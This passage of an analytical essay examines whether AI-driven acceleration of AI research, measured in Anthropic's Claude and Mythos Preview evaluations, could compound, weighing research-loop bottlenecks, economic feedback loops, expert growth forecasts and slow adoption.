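The most relevant test for prediction measured how well Claude chooses what a researcher should try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful approach, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This shows progress between models, but it doesn't show that Mythos chooses better than people, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. An AI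 judge may also prefer the suggestions of a similar AI.

Claude is stronger when someone else sets the goal. Claude Opus 4 sped up a small model's training code about threefold on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. In another project, Claude agents looked for a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. So a method found on a small, easily scored problem may not work on the system a company wants to improve.

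Anthropic argues that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose research directions, because people could spend all their time choosing them and leave the rest to AI. This would speed up research, but by at most 20 times if choosing directions takes 5% of the work and stays at human speed. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, four or five generations would use up that gain. For acceleration to continue, AI would also have to get better at choosing directions, or choosing them would have to take less work.

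### Where the research loop could stall

The same kind of limit applies inside an AI system. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times more efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45%, and the total reduction can never exceed 50%, however efficient that stage becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration in progress a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to observers who say that AI research agents are taking only the low-hanging fruit, and compares the agents to robots that help to pick apples. Agents that find only the easiest improvements may improve algorithms quickly at first and then slow down.

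Acceleration could also stay narrow. An AI may get better at tasks it can check quickly, such as speeding up code, without improving at tasks with slow or unclear feedback. Forecasting world events has slow feedback because forecasts can't be checked until the events happen. The research loop could therefore keep producing better algorithms without producing better forecasters. Whether it leads to superprediction depends on whether gains in AI research transfer to other domains, a question the training experiments left open.

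Revenue from more capable AI can also pay for more computing power. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the research and economic loops add up, so neither has to exceed 1 alone. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, economic loops with a combined strength of 0.44 would reach the threshold. Nobody has estimated the strength of the economic loops well. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. The strength of these loops therefore depends partly on what investors expect future models to earn. But a company that sells AI for many purposes can draw on a much larger market than a trader can.

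### Forecasts of economic growth

If AI progress compounds, it should eventually affect the wider economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public how large the effect would be. The median answer in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2%. At 2.5%, the economy doubles in about 28 years.

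According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the study, the 69 economists gave rapid progress an average chance of 14%. In that scenario, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots can do almost all housework and factory work. Even then, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, a large gain but far short of an intelligence explosion. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy run by machines, which Yudkowsky cites, output takes between a month and a year to double.

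The economists' main reasons were slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build power stations and factories. Some also doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none has done so before.

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so the 14% may be too low, but raising it wouldn't change the growth forecast much. Even an economist who was certain of rapid progress would expect 3.5% growth if they agreed with the median forecast. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Good forecasts of AI progress therefore won't settle the disagreement, and forecasters have no close historical precedent to use for a base rate.

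### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give a more detailed reason to expect slow growth. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them, and argue that adoption takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years to have a clear effect on productivity after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned buildings, jobs and training around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve.

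Some of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, and they attribute this largely to safety, because errors in complex models are hard to find. For example, a hospital system for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had used information from after the diagnosis. But slow adoption may have sacrificed little accuracy here, since complex methods added little in the Fragile Families studies.

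The figures on use are older and probably too low by now. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is much faster inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the share of code written by Claude rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about 15 months.

Slow adoption is therefore a stronger argument against rapid economic growth than against faster AI research. A laboratory can use its own model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Adoption matters more to the economic loop because customers must find uses for AI before they will pay for the next round of computing power. Political opposition can also slow that loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
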